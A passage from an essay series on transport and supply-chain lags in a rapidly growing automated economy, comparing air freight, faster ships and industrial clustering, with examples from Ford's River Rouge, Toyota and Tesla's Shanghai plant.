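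Binder finds that the doubling time rises roughly in proportion to the lag. A month of delay on all new capital would then add about three and a half months to the first doubling. The effect shrinks once the economy has the right mix of sectors. A half-year lag adds only half a year to the second doubling, which takes 1.9 years instead of 1.4.

This is the strongest argument in the series that freight matters, even though freight delays growth by months rather than capping its rate. Part of the delay may never occur, because investors may already have expanded the production of robots and machinery by the time AI can do all the work, which would save some of the early rounds. But Part 2 assumes a mature automated economy from the first day, and early projects would probably take longer than later ones.

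### Imports and order queues

Part 1 assumes that the United States has no foreign trade, and Part 2 keeps net exports at today's level and assumes that domestic plants supply all additional production. The tables include the imported parts that American factories use, but the calculation assumes that American plants could make more of them with American methods. This makes most journeys shorter than they are now.

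The Commodity Flow Survey has a similar bias. It covers shipments from businesses in the United States, so it records a Japanese gearbox leaving the importer's warehouse in California but not its voyage across the Pacific. Ocean shipping is one of Binder's seven categories, but it will rarely appear as a commodity's main mode of transport in data that start at the American warehouse.

Binder also calculated growth rates for other rich countries, using data for 45 broad sectors. Excluding the United Kingdom and Ireland, where the data have known problems, the rates range from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average of 0.54 matches the American figure from the same data. But he treats each country as a closed economy, so these results show that production methods are similar but don't test how growth changes when parts have to cross an ocean. He left out China because he couldn't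 find reliable data, although he expects it to grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour.

The world as a whole has no outside trading partners, so it should be modelled as a closed economy, with transport times that include sea voyages between continents. At a growth rate of 0.68 per year, a 41-day delay on every input would raise the doubling time by 7%, from 372 days to about 399. This overstates the slowdown because many inputs, such as cement and most steel, would come from nearby.

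Binder's decision to leave out order queues is easier to defend. In steady growth at the maximum rate, every sector has the capacity the others need, so no queue should form. Sectors can be short of capacity in the early years, but Part 2 already accounts for this by limiting each sector's output to what its plants can produce. If there are too few transformer factories, that limit slows growth, so adding today's waiting time for a transformer as a lag would count the same shortage twice.

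Binder expects shortages during this period. Investors would outbid each other for machinery and construction workers, and prices of physical goods would rise at first. Part 2's planner avoids some of these problems by knowing from the start which sectors will have shortages. Real buyers would have to find this out, and might order too much or build things in the wrong sequence.

### Chips and complex machines

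Part 4 covers electricity and says little about robots, vehicles or chips. Binder acknowledges that these products have longer supply chains and more demanding manufacturing, which could limit growth more than energy does. He considers them harder to analyse from first principles.

In the comments on Part 1, one reader suggested that expanding production of the most advanced chips could be the main bottleneck to growth. Binder (commenting as djbinder) replied that he was asking how fast an economy already built for growth could grow. He doubted that chip production would limit such an economy, because "it's just not that large a fraction of the physical capital required". He also said that more production can make up for longer lead times. If chips take longer to make, the industry can start more of them, which is the effect that the factor e^(gτ) describes in the equation for uneven lags.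 The reader still thought chips could become the bottleneck, perhaps after the fourth doubling if not from the first.

The faster the industry grows, the more chips it has to start for each one it finishes. Suppose chips and other electronics make up 5% of the cost of new capital and have a lag of 160 days, roughly the total for the AI server, while everything else is instant. A doubling time of 253 days then rises to 260, so Binder's answer works. A doubling time of 30 days rises to 46, and the electronics industry has to start about eleven times as many products each day as it finishes. At that speed, the commenter's worry is much more reasonable. But only nine of the server's 160 or so days are freight, so faster shipping would hardly help.

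Freight matters more for heavy machines. In Binder's fastest-growing mix of sectors, machinery and robots make up about a fifth of output. If a fifth of new capital, by cost, had the robot's mean freight lag of 44 days and the rest had no lag, a doubling time of 253 days would rise to 259, and one of 30 days would rise to about 38.

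## Air freight and faster ships

The robot's last journey, from eastern China to Chicago, accounts for 41 of the 44 days that freight adds to its mean lag. It would take about five days by air. Air freight costs 15 to 30 times as much as container shipping, so whether it is worth the money depends on how fast the industry is growing and on the robot's value density (its value per kilogram).

### Times and prices by air

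Shanghai to Chicago is about 11,300 km by air, or 13 hours of flying, usually with a stop in Anchorage to refuel. As with sea freight, the cargo spends most of the journey on the ground. A truck takes up to a day to bring it to the airport. Over the next day or two, a forwarder loads it onto aircraft pallets with other customers' goods, screens it for explosives, clears it through export customs and waits for the booked flight. In Chicago, unloading and import customs take about a day, and delivery by truck takes most of another. Ordinary air freight therefore takes roughly four to six days from door to door. Express couriers, which have their own aircraft and file the customs papers before landing, often take two or three days.

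Air freight from China to North America cost $9.25 per kilogram in mid-November 2026, the most since June 2022, according to prices from the freight platform Freightos reported in MundoMarítimo's *Tarifas de carga aérea entre China y Norteamérica* (2026). Earlier that month, shipping a container from China to the US West Coast cost $6,000 to $6,300, according to Emiliani's *Carriers defend ocean floors as holiday ocean demand subsides* (2026). For a container holding 10 to 20 tonnes, that is 30 to 60 cents per kilogram.

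The air price was unusually high because of the holiday season and a shortage of space, having risen 65% since the start of October, when it must have been about $5.60. Jet fuel also cost more than twice as much in early November as a year before, according to MundoMarítimo's *Tarifas globales de carga aérea aumentan un 8,2% en el cuarto trimestre* (2026). Other routes are cheaper, with a worldwide average of $3.67 in October for cargo booked at short notice, according to Logupdate Africa's *Air cargo tonnages from Africa rise 10% in October*. A reasonable estimate of the extra cost of flying is therefore $4 per kilogram in a normal year, and $9 for crossing the Pacific in November 2026.

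Bulky goods cost more per kilogram to fly because airlines usually charge for at least 167 kg per cubic metre. The shipper of a 60 kg robot that needs a large crate might pay for 120 kg.

### What importers pay to save a day

Importers already choose between air and sea for many goods, and Hummels and Schaur (2013), in *Time as a Trade Barrier*, used these choices to estimate how much a day is worth to them. Their US import data record, for each product and exporting country, how much arrived by air, how much by sea, and where it entered the United States. An earlier report by Hummels, Minor and colleagues (2007), *Calculating Tariff Equivalents for Time in Trade*, includes the same kind of data for 1991 to 2005 and a table of sailing times between ports.

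In Hummels and Schaur's model, an exporter can use either fast, expensive air cargo or slow, cheap sea cargo. Buyers want less of a good when its delivered price rises and more of it when it comes sooner. In simplified form, the relationship is

ln(air sales / sea sales) = −a × ln(air price / sea price) + b × (days saved) + other differences

Here *a* measures how strongly buyers respond to price, and *b* how strongly they respond to time. The ratio *b*/*a* is the price change that has the same effect as one day. Suppose a 10% rise in the relative price of air delivery cuts relative air sales by a fifth, while ten extra days at sea raise them by a fifth. A day is then worth about 1% of the price.

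The "other differences" are a problem because goods that fly may be better made than goods that go by sea, and buyers may value them more for that reason. Hummels and Schaur dealt with this by comparing imports to the two US coasts. A ship from Rotterdam takes much longer to reach Long Beach than New York, but a plane takes only a few hours longer to reach California. If a German product becomes better or more fashionable, sales should change on both coasts. If a larger share of it goes by air to California than to New York, and freight prices can't explain the gap, the longer voyage is probably the reason.

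Hummels and Schaur found that each day in transit has the same effect as a tariff of 0.6% to 2.1%. Their 2012 working paper had put the upper end at 2.3%. Trade in parts and components was the most sensitive to time. This makes sense because a missing part can stop a whole assembly line, while a late finished product usually delays only its own sale. Factories with several stages of production also tend to keep little stock, which works only if parts arrive on time.

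In the 2007 report, saving a day in transit was worth nothing for crude oil, coal or fertiliser, 0.9% of the cargo's value for fruit and vegetables, and 2% for road vehicles. The average sea voyage to the United States took 18 days, so a fruit importer would pay the equivalent of a 16% tariff to avoid that delay.

Like other tariff equivalents, these percentages measure what buyers would pay to avoid a delay, not how much the delay would slow an industry's growth. Some buyers pay for speed so that goods arrive while demand is high. An industry that builds machines for its own use would be less affected by changes in fashion, so part of this value might disappear. The estimates also rely on goods shipped by both air and sea, so they provide little information about steel or ore, which are rarely shipped by air.

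These figures are still useful for comparison with growth. An industry would value a day at 0.6% for growth alone if it doubled every 116 days, and at 2.1% if it doubled every 33 days. At a doubling time of about a year, growth makes a day worth only about 0.2%. Importers' existing reasons for flying goods would therefore matter more than growth, unless industry doubled much faster than once a year.

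A firm can use both air and sea freight. Hummels and colleagues describe research by Schaur showing that firms fly more of their goods when demand is volatile, and fly in extra goods when demand is unusually high. A plant in Chicago could similarly bring most of its motors by sea and fly in a few when a ship was late. It would then need less safety stock while paying the air rate on only a small part of its supply.

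### The break-even value density

Suppose a kilogram of parts costs v dollars and arrives Δt days later by sea than by air. To have the parts on the same day, a buyer who chooses the ship has to pay for them Δt days earlier. In an industry growing at the rate g, the same money could have gone into other machines and grown to v × e^(gΔt) in the meantime. The slower journey therefore costs v × (e^(gΔt) − 1) in lost growth. If flying costs an extra c dollars per kilogram, the two options cost the same when

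v = c / (e^(gΔt) − 1)

If air freight costs an extra $4 per kilogram and saves 30 days, a business that pays 8% a year for capital should fly goods worth more than about $600 per kilogram. This break-even value falls to $59 if industry grows at 0.8 per year, doubling in about ten and a half months. If industry doubles every 30 days, a 30-day wait costs as much as the goods, so the break-even value is $4.

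The table applies these three thresholds to goods that a growing industry would need. The goods' values are rough estimates and vary a lot between models, particularly for machine tools and motors.

| Good | Value per kg | 8% a year (threshold $600) | 0.8 a year (threshold $59) | Doubling every 30 days (threshold $4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged AI processor | Over $100,000 | Air | Air | Air |
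| AI server | $2,000 | Air | Air | Air |
| Humanoid robot | $500 | Sea | Air | Air |
| Machine tool | $20 | Sea | Sea | Air |
| Industrial motor | $15 | Sea | Sea | Air |
| Copper | $12 | Sea | Sea | Air |
| Steel | $0.80 | Sea | Sea | Sea |

At an extra cost of $9 per kilogram, the thresholds rise to about $1,360, $130 and $9, but every good in the table still travels by the same mode. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, the robot would still go by air even if its crate doubled the cost.

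The formula sets the threshold too high for parts that delay other machines. If a $50 bearing holds up a $100,000 machine, the buyer should compare the cost of flying the bearing with the value of having the machine sooner. Almost any such part is worth flying. This helps explain why trade in components is so sensitive to time, and why the most valuable use of air freight in a growing industry might be to correct mistakes.

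### Aircraft also cost more when growth is fast

A more serious problem at high growth rates is that the formula treats the price of air freight as fixed. Aircraft are capital too, so an industry that builds cargo aircraft gives up other machines it could have built, and that loss is larger when growth is faster.

Suppose a freighter costs $180 million and can carry 100 tonnes. It might make 230 round trips a year between China and the United States, flying east full and returning nearly empty, and so deliver 23,000 tonnes a year. The capital tied up in the aircraft would cost about 60 cents per kilogram delivered at 8% a year, about $6.30 at a growth rate of 0.8 per year, and $66 at a 30-day doubling time.

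Adding these increases to the original $4 raises the break-even value to about $140 per kilogram at 0.8 per year, and to about $70 at a 30-day doubling time. In both cases robots would still go by air, but machine tools, motors and copper would go by sea. The $4 threshold in the table is therefore misleading for an industry that has to build its own aircraft. It might be right for an industry that could use existing aircraft at existing prices, but that industry would soon run out of aircraft. Automation could make aircraft much cheaper, which would lower the thresholds.

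### How much aircraft can carry

Ships carried 12,720 million tonnes in 2024, according to UNCTAD figures in IIMS's *Review of Maritime Transport 2025 Report published by UNCTAD*. UNCTAD expected seaborne tonnage to grow by 0.5% in 2025. Aircraft carry roughly 70 million tonnes a year, or about one tonne for every 180 that go by sea. Moving a tenth of the world's container cargo to aircraft would almost quadruple air freight tonnage.

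Air cargo isn't growing fast enough to change this. Measured in tonne-kilometres (weight times distance), demand rose 3.4% in 2025 and capacity rose 3.7%, according to the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026). IATA's *Air Cargo Monthly Analysis* reports that airlines filled only 45.7% of their cargo capacity that year, so in theory they could carry about twice as much without new aircraft. But much of the empty space is on return flights, or in passenger planes on routes with little demand for cargo, so it would be of little use to a robot maker in China with customers in Chicago.

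Boeing, the main maker of large freighters, can't add capacity quickly. It delivered 21 freighters of its 777 model between January and late October 2026, according to Mint's *How dispute with sole supplier of an ‘indispensable’ part forced Boeing*. In the example above, carrying a million tonnes a year from China to the United States would take 43 of these aircraft. One container ship making nine trips a year with 100,000 tonnes on each would carry nearly as much.

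Production of the 777 freighter had been stopped for almost two months when Catchpole (2026) reported on it in *Boeing supplier dispute has halted 777 freighter production for two months*. Boeing had been in a dispute with Vaero, a small Florida company and the only supplier of a set of ribs for the rear edge of the wing. The two companies settled in late September, but production still hadn't resumed a month later, and Boeing was trying to make the ribs itself. Xeneta doesn't expect Airbus's new A350 freighter to enter service before the end of 2027, or Boeing's new 777-8F before 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *Air Cargo Demand Growth To Slow in 2027 as Rates Fall* (2026). It expects world air cargo capacity to grow by 3% to 5% in 2027, with the upper end depending on peace in the Middle East.

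An automated industry that doubled every year could presumably double its output of aircraft every year, once it had the right factories. The shortage of aircraft would be worst during the first few doublings, when the industry would depend on today's fleet and suppliers.

Fuel is a more lasting obstacle for heavy goods. A long-haul freighter burns about 150 grams of fuel per tonne-kilometre of cargo, including the nearly empty return flight, compared with about 3 grams for a large container ship. Flying a kilogram of cargo from Shanghai to Chicago therefore takes about 1.7 kg of fuel, which contains more than three times the energy needed to make a kilogram of steel from ore. Binder's finding that transport takes negligible energy wouldn't hold for heavy goods sent by air.

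### Servers and chipmaking tools

The AI industry already pays to fly its servers. They are worth enough per kilogram to justify air freight even at ordinary interest rates, and they lose value as newer models come out. Flying a 1.4-tonne rack worth $3 million costs about $13,000 at November's price, less than half a percent of its value.

This trade has become large enough to affect freight prices. Demand for air cargo between Asia and North America was 17% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, the eighth month of growth in a row. Judah Levine, head of research at Freightos, told MundoMarítimo that cargo for building data centres was one of the main sources of growth. The route from southern Asia to North America was the most expensive in the quarterly survey that MundoMarítimo reports, at $7.08 per kilogram, up 70.5% from a year earlier. The demand came from semiconductors, servers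 and other equipment for AI, according to the survey.

Air cargo reached a record worldwide in 2025, but IATA reports that North American demand fell by 2.2%, mainly because trade across the Pacific was weak. Air freight prices from China to North America still reached $8 per kilogram that December.

AI equipment can't explain all of the increase in 2026. At $2,000 per kilogram, half a trillion dollars' worth of servers would weigh only 250,000 tonnes, or about 0.4% of a year's air cargo. Some of the power and cooling equipment for data centres probably flies too. Xeneta also attributes the year's strong demand to businesses building up stock because of the wars and to disruption at sea, which pushed some cargo onto aircraft. High fuel prices raised rates further. Even so, a fairly small tonnage on a few routes can contribute to a large price rise.

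Chipmaking tools go by air for a different reason, to keep a fab from standing idle. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, ships them in pieces, and one machine can fill about three Boeing 747s. A machine that costs $200 million and weighs 180 tonnes is worth about $1,100 per kilogram. That is slightly below the break-even value at 8% annual interest and $9 per kilogram of extra freight, so sea freight would be slightly cheaper if interest on the machine were the only concern. But the flight costs $1.6 million, while a $20 billion fab that stands idle for a month because one machine is missing incurs about $130 million in interest on the building and the other tools.

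### Faster ships

Goods that are too heavy to fly can travel on faster ships instead. Water resistance rises roughly with the square of a ship's speed, and the power needed is resistance multiplied by speed, so power rises roughly with the cube of speed. A ship that sails twice as fast needs about eight times the power for half as long, so it burns about four times as much fuel on each trip. At high speeds, the waves the ship makes can increase the power needed even more steeply.

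In 1972 and 1973, the American shipping line Sea-Land put into service eight SL-7 container ships that could sail at 33 knots, about twice the speed of a typical container ship today. Each had steam turbines of 120,000 horsepower and burned about 500 tonnes of fuel a day at full speed. At that speed, a ship takes just over a week from Shanghai to Los Angeles, compared with 15 days at 16 knots.

The ships could reach 33 knots, but they failed commercially because the price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74 and Sea-Land had to run them more slowly to save fuel. In the early 1980s it sold all eight to the US Navy, which needed fast ships to carry military equipment in an emergency.

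The extra fuel for a fast ship costs little compared with a flight. Between Shanghai and Los Angeles, an SL-7 carrying 16,500 tonnes would have burned about 220 grams of fuel per kilogram of cargo, or about 15 cents' worth at $700 per tonne of fuel. A large modern ship needs about 2 cents' worth at 16 knots and, by the cube law, would need about 9 cents' worth at 32 knots. Doubling the speed therefore adds roughly 10 cents per kilogram to the fuel cost.

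Smaller increases in speed are better value. In the early 2000s, shipping lines ordered many container ships that could sail at 24 or 25 knots, then slowed them down later when fuel was expensive and there were too many ships. A ship at 24 knots takes ten days to cross the Pacific and burns 2.25 times as much fuel as one at 16 knots. The table shows which goods would be worth sending faster, calculated with the formula for air freight.

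| Speed | Extra fuel cost per kg | Days saved | Break-even at 8% a year | At 0.8 a year | Doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 knots | $0.03 | 5 | $27 | $2.70 | $0.25 |
| 32 knots | $0.10 | 7 | $65 | $6.50 | $0.57 |

A container's contents are typically worth only a few dollars per kilogram, so it makes sense for ships to sail slowly today. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, copper, motors and machine tools would all be worth shipping at 24 knots rather than 16. Shipping them at 32 knots would also be better than at 16, but most of the benefit comes from the increase to 24. If industry doubled every 30 days, even steel would be worth shipping faster.

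The cost of capital favours faster ships, although it counted against aircraft. A faster ship makes more trips a year, so the industry needs fewer ships. Suppose a $150 million ship carries 100,000 tonnes from Asia and 40,000 tonnes back, and spends ten days of each round trip in port. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, raising its speed from 16 to 24 knots reduces its capital cost by about 2.4 cents per kilogram of cargo. This almost pays for the extra fuel, before counting any benefit from receiving the cargo sooner. At a 30-day doubling time, the saving is about 25 cents per kilogram, and almost any container ship should sail as fast as its engines allow.

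Engine power would limit how much faster ships could sail. A large container ship might use 20 to 25 megawatts at 16 knots. At 24 knots, it would need 70 to 85 megawatts, which is about what the largest marine diesel engines produce. At 32 knots, it would need 160 to 200 megawatts, so the ship would have to carry several engines and give up some of its cargo space. Many newer ships couldn't reach even 24 knots, because their owners never planned to sail fast and chose smaller engines.

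Faster sailing also doesn't reduce the time spent in ports and on land. The 41-day journey to Chicago would take 36 days with a ship at 24 knots, and about 34 at 32 knots. If better ports and daily sailings had already shortened the journey to 28 days, the 24-knot ship would cut it to 23. Faster ships save more time on longer voyages. The same ship would sail from Shanghai to Rotterdam in 18 days via Suez instead of 27, or in 24 days round the Cape instead of 36.

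Bulk carriers have less room to speed up. Their wide, blunt hulls carry a lot of ore cheaply but meet far more resistance at high speed, so few could go much faster than 15 knots. At that speed, copper concentrate would get from Chile to Shanghai in 28 days instead of 35.

### How much value and how much mass could go faster

Air freight already carries a large share of trade by value. In 2004, more than a third of US imports and more than half of US exports went by air, excluding trade with neighbouring countries, according to Hummels and colleagues. But most goods are worth far too little per kilogram to ship by air. Ganapati and Wong (2023), in *How Far Goods Travel*, measured world trade in 2020 at 78 trillion tonne-kilometres and 57,000 trillion dollar-kilometres. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an average value of about 73 cents per kilogram in 2000 dollars, or a little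 over a dollar today. This average is weighted by distance and mostly reflects raw materials.

If industry doubles about once a year, flying is worth the extra cost for goods worth more than about $60 to $140 per kilogram. Many goods above that level, such as chips and medicines, already fly. A reasonable guess is that between a third and a half of long-distance trade by value could go by air, but only about 1% by mass. Even to carry that 1%, airlines would have to nearly double their present tonnage.

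Containers carry about 15% of seaborne tonnage and most of the value of goods that don't go by air. These goods could arrive five to twelve days sooner on the main routes from China if ships sailed at 24 knots. The other 85% of the tonnage is mainly bulk cargo such as ore, coal, oil and grain, which faster transport would speed up by a fifth at most.

Goods can move faster over land without flying. In *AI's Impact on the Physical World*, Vernon expects conventional air freight to remain a niche, at more than $2 per ton-mile within the United States compared with 10 to 30 cents for a full truck. Vernon proposes small driverless vehicles that each carry a single pallet straight to the customer, avoiding the 12 to 48 hours that goods now spend in each distribution centre. They could cross the continental United States in about two days, at a similar cost to today's trucks. This could help with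 steel and machinery if the supplier is on the same continent.

Finished robots are among the easiest heavy products to ship faster. A million of them would weigh about 60,000 tonnes, less than a thousandth of a year's air cargo. Flying them to Chicago would cut the freight part of their mean lag from 44 days to about eight. In the earlier example, where machines with the robot's freight lag made up a fifth of new capital, freight lengthened a 30-day doubling time to about 38 days. If all those machines were as valuable per kilogram as the robot and went by air, the doubling time would be 31 to 33 days, depending on the cost of the aircraft. Machine tools at $20 per kilogram would still have to go by sea.

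## Colocation and industrial clusters

Colocation means placing successive production steps on one site or within a short drive of each other. It can cut transit times far more than faster transport can, and it works for steel as well as for chips. Machine tools, for example, are too heavy to fly, but they don't need to cross an ocean if they are made near their users. Binder's fastest solar-grid estimates, with doubling times of about ten days, depend on colocation.

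### One site, a cluster or a region

On an integrated site, such as a steelworks that feeds a car plant over its own railway, goods reach the next step within hours and never pass through a port. In a cluster, separate firms are within a day's drive of one another. Goods travel between them by truck rather than ship, and go through customs only if a border runs through the cluster. A self-sufficient region or country makes everything it needs within its borders, so its goods avoid ocean voyages and customs delays, but they may spend several days on the road between plants.

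The robot from the earlier example gives a rough idea of how much each arrangement shortens the doubling time. Weighted by cost, its parts make about two and a half journeys, including the 41-day delivery of the finished robot to Chicago. Suppose instead that every journey takes three days in a self-sufficient region, one day in a cluster or one hour on an integrated site, except that the cluster and the site still get their copper from Chile by sea. The table treats the resulting mean freight lag as a delay on all capital and uses the one-good equation to calculate the doubling time.

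| Arrangement | Mean freight lag | Doubling time, if 365 days without freight | If 30 days without freight | If 7 days without freight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots shipped from China to Chicago | 44 days | 394 days | 53 days | 24 days |
| Self-sufficient region | 8 days | 370 | 35 | 11 |
| Cluster | 3 days | 367 | 32 | 9 |
| Integrated site | 4 hours | 365 | 30 | 7 |

Most of the gain comes from making the robots on the same continent as their buyers. Moving every step from a cluster to a single site saves only another two or three days of freight, which hardly matters unless industry doubles in a week or so.

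Colocation also reduces the stock that plants hold. Suppose the plant that uses 100 motors a day has a nearby supplier that delivers in six hours, with a standard deviation of about two and a half hours. The safety-stock formula then gives 23 motors, or less than a quarter of a day's demand, compared with ten days' demand when the motors came from Shanghai. With eight deliveries a day instead of one a week, the total lag falls from more than 53 days to about half a day.

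### From ore to car at River Rouge

Henry Ford came closer than anyone else to putting a whole industry on one site. Supplier failures and wartime shortages had stopped work at his Highland Park car plant several times, according to the trade magazine Assembly. He responded by buying mines, forests, ships and a railway. Between 1917 and 1928 he built a works on the River Rouge near Detroit that turned raw materials from the mines and forests into cars.

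Ford's *Today and Tomorrow* (1926) puts the time from the mine to a finished car at 81 hours. In Ford's example, an ore boat takes 48 hours from Marquette on Lake Superior and docks at eight on Monday morning, and within ten minutes the ore is on its way to the blast furnace. By noon on Tuesday, the foundry has cast the iron. Workers then perform 58 operations in 55 minutes, the engine is ready by three o'clock, and a customer near Detroit can have the car by five. The steps inside the works therefore took 33 hours, and the boat trip accounted for about 60% of the total. By 1940, the company was advertising 28 hours for the steps inside the works (The Henry Ford museum, *Ford Rouge Plant Pictorial Flow Chart*).

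The 81 hours are the time along one fast path, not the mean lag. Ford claimed that the average was no more than five days, including storage, but his other figures suggest it was longer. His departments held an average of just under ten days' supply, and parts then spent 6.16 days on their way to branch assembly plants. The company had about $50 million of inventory and could make 8,000 cars a day. A firm's mean lag equals its inventory divided by its daily cost of goods, so if a car cost about $350 to make, the mean lag was about 18 working days.

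That is still fast, because it covers several tiers of production, starting with Ford's own mines, whereas listed US manufacturers in 2018 had a mean lag of 66 days within a single firm. But even Ford had to keep large stocks of ore, because the Great Lakes froze every winter and the blast furnaces needed enough to last until spring.

The Rouge was never self-sufficient and always had at least 6,000 suppliers, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Rouge Factory Tour* (2025). Henry Ford thought a large plant paid only if it handled heavy, bulky materials, and that a small plant making one part was usually cheaper. He also spread final assembly over 31 branches because a railway wagon could carry 130 unassembled car bodies but only seven complete ones.

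After Ford died in 1947, his successors bought more from suppliers and gradually gave up mining, lumbering and glassmaking. Some older plants closed partly because of new pollution rules. The steelworks became part of a separate company in 1981, and Ford sold it in 1989, along with the docks. Slow transport had little to do with these decisions. For a company growing by a few per cent a year, getting iron into a car several days sooner saved little more than the interest on the cost of the iron.

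### Toyota, Shenzhen and Tesla

Toyota showed that separate firms could achieve much of what Ford wanted from a single site. Most of its suppliers were within about 150 km of its assembly plants around Toyota City, while General Motors' suppliers were typically several hundred kilometres away. Jeffrey Dyer compared Toyota, Nissan and 96 of their suppliers with the three big American carmakers and 125 of their suppliers. According to Wharton Magazine, Toyota and its suppliers held about a quarter as much inventory relative to sales as their American counterparts.

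If the plants in the robot example cut their storage by the same proportion, storage would contribute 28 days to the mean lag instead of 111. This 83-day reduction is nearly twice the robot's entire freight lag. Distance only partly explains Toyota's low stocks, though. Its suppliers also stationed engineers at its plants, and Japanese suppliers had invested more in equipment useful only to their main customer.

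Factories can keep inventories low without having their suppliers next door. In the 1990s, American assembly plants near the centre of the car industry's main corridor kept inventories low with 70% to 80% of their supplier plants within a day's drive.

Shenzhen's main advantage in electronics is the speed of finding and making parts, rather than of delivering them. A former Apple executive told the *New York Times* in 2012 that a nearby Chinese factory could supply a slightly altered screw in three hours. When Apple began assembling a desktop computer in Texas, its local screw maker could produce at most 1,000 screws a day, and Texas lacked a second screw maker with spare capacity. The shortage helped to delay sales by months, although screws from China could have arrived by air in less than a week.

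Tesla's Shanghai plant shows how quickly a new factory can join an existing cluster. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and had the plant running by the end of the year, according to the Lin-gang Special Area, the plant's district. About 30% of its parts then came from within China (Fortune, 2019). The share had risen to 86% two years later (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce, *Shanghai gigafactory boosts Tesla's global delivery speed*, 2022) and to over 95% by August 2022 (Pandaily, *Localization Rate of Tesla China's Supply Chain Exceeds 95%*).

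Progress then slowed. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla Shanghai factory hits 4m car output mark* (2025) still gives a domestic share of 95%, and CnEVPost reported 98% in November 2026. The imported share therefore halved roughly every eight or nine months at first, but took more than four years to fall from just under 5% to 2%.

These percentages overstate how local the supply chain is, because they count parts from anywhere in China and a Chinese supplier may itself use imported materials. Many of the suppliers are close, however. Gao lists Suzhou, Ningbo and Nantong among their locations, all within a few hours' drive. Tesla also benefited from arriving in the world's largest car market, where many of the firms it needed already existed. Hardly any other region could have supplied 95% of a car's parts so soon.

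Shorter journeys for parts can also come with longer journeys for the finished product. *Shanghai Gigafactory key to Tesla's global drive* (Ren, 2026) reports that the Shanghai plant exported more than 35,000 cars in October 2025, and that more than 60 of its roughly 400 Chinese suppliers now serve Tesla's plants elsewhere. A single cluster that supplies the whole world sends its most valuable goods on the longest journeys, so an industry trying to grow quickly would do better to build several clusters.

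### Why firms cluster and why they spread out

In 1890, Alfred Marshall gave three reasons why industries cluster. Firms in the same place can share specialised suppliers, hire from the same pool of skilled workers, and learn from each other. In 2010, Ellison, Glaeser and Kerr tested these explanations on American manufacturing and found evidence for all three, but trade between suppliers and customers was particularly important.

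Full automation would weaken the other two reasons to cluster. A new plant could copy its robots' software from an old one on its first day, so it wouldn't need to be near experienced workers. AI systems could also share designs and production data over any distance, though it might still be easier to work out why a bearing keeps failing if the bearing and the machine are in the same building. Nearby suppliers would remain useful because parts would still take time to travel, and the faster industry grew, the more output each day in transit would forgo.

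Firms spread out mainly to find cheaper labour, to use specialists in other countries, to serve distant customers from large plants, or to avoid tariffs. Wages would no longer matter if robots did the work. Much of today's shipping between Asia and North America exists because Asian labour was cheaper, and an automated industry would have little reason to repeat that pattern. A region with expensive electricity could import the most energy-intensive materials and make everything else itself.

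Specialisation and economies of scale would persist after automation. So would trade policy, which can encourage local production through a tariff on finished machines or prevent it through a ban on exporting a critical tool. Pollution and competition for land would also limit the size of a cluster, perhaps more than they do now, because rapid growth would fill sites quickly. But a cluster without workers wouldn't need housing or schools, so it could be built in a sunny desert near a mine.

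### Ore, energy and machines with only one maker

A mine has to be where the ore is, but the plant that processes the ore can be built elsewhere. In 1909 the German economist Alfred Weber published a theory of where to put such plants. He looked for the site that required the fewest tonne-kilometres of transport, counting both materials and products. His material index is the weight of the materials that come from particular places divided by the weight of the product. Water and air don't count because they are available almost everywhere. If a plant uses only one material that counts and its index is above 1, the best site is beside the source of that material.

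Chile's large copper mines produce ore that is typically less than 1% copper, so a tonne of metal requires more than 100 tonnes of ore. The mines turn the ore into concentrate on site instead of shipping it across the Pacific. If the concentrate is 28% copper, each tonne of metal still requires about 3.6 tonnes of concentrate, so smelting in Chile instead of China would cut the tonnage shipped by 72%.

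For iron, the best site is harder to find. Ford's blast furnaces used two tons of ore, one ton of coke and half a ton of limestone for every ton of iron, which gives a material index of 3.5. The ore mine is certainly the best site for a furnace if the ore weighs at least as much as everything else that would have to move. But the coke, limestone and finished iron together weigh 2.5 tons, more than the ore, so the best site may be somewhere in between. The Rouge was in such a place, with ore arriving by boat from the north, coal arriving by train from Kentucky, and the foundry beside the engine plant.

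Weber's method saves transport capacity but not necessarily time, because the metal makes the same voyage as the concentrate. However, that voyage added less than two hours to the robot's mean lag, so distant ore is a weak reason to expect a high minimum doubling time. An industry can smelt its copper in Chile and still build its machines close to where they will be used.

A cluster can usually bring in energy more easily than it can replace missing ore. Power lines can carry electricity a thousand kilometres with modest losses, and solar panels work almost anywhere. A region with weak sunlight would need more panels, which would slow its growth, but electricity, unlike shipped ore, wouldn't spend weeks in transit. But aluminium smelters are sometimes built near cheap power, because making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity. Iceland, for example, smelts imported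 alumina using its cheap hydroelectric and geothermal power.

Some equipment has only one maker, such as ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Their mirrors come from Zeiss in southern Germany, and important parts of their light sources come from San Diego. ASML delivers only about 50 of these machines a year. A new chip cluster would have to import them until someone reproduced ASML's factory and its suppliers, which could take many years. But the machines take many months to build and only a few days to ship by air, so they limit capacity much more than they add to freight delays.

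### How much can a cluster make for itself?

Ford's Rouge plant could turn ore into cars, but it couldn't have built a copy of itself. Henry Ford wrote in 1926 that his company could make only a small part of the machinery it used.

Closure is the share of its own parts that a self-reproducing system can make. The idea was central to a 1980 NASA summer study, published in *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), which considered a factory that would build copies of itself on the Moon. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe one version, a 100-ton "seed" factory that would mine the soil around it and grow outwards. They made the factory circular to keep internal distances short.

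*Feasibility*, the part of the NASA study that deals with closure, cites earlier work on space manufacturing that considered 90% to 96% closure attainable. The remaining 4% to 10% would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make. Full closure is difficult because every machine added to produce a missing part has parts of its own. The list of parts eventually ends if each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part to make it, but grows forever if each requires more than one. The world economy can make all its own machines, but the study's team didn't know how small a self-sufficient system could be.

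Rare materials make the last few per cent especially expensive. For each element n, the team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process to make one kilogram of itself:

R_n = O_n / (E_n × I_n)

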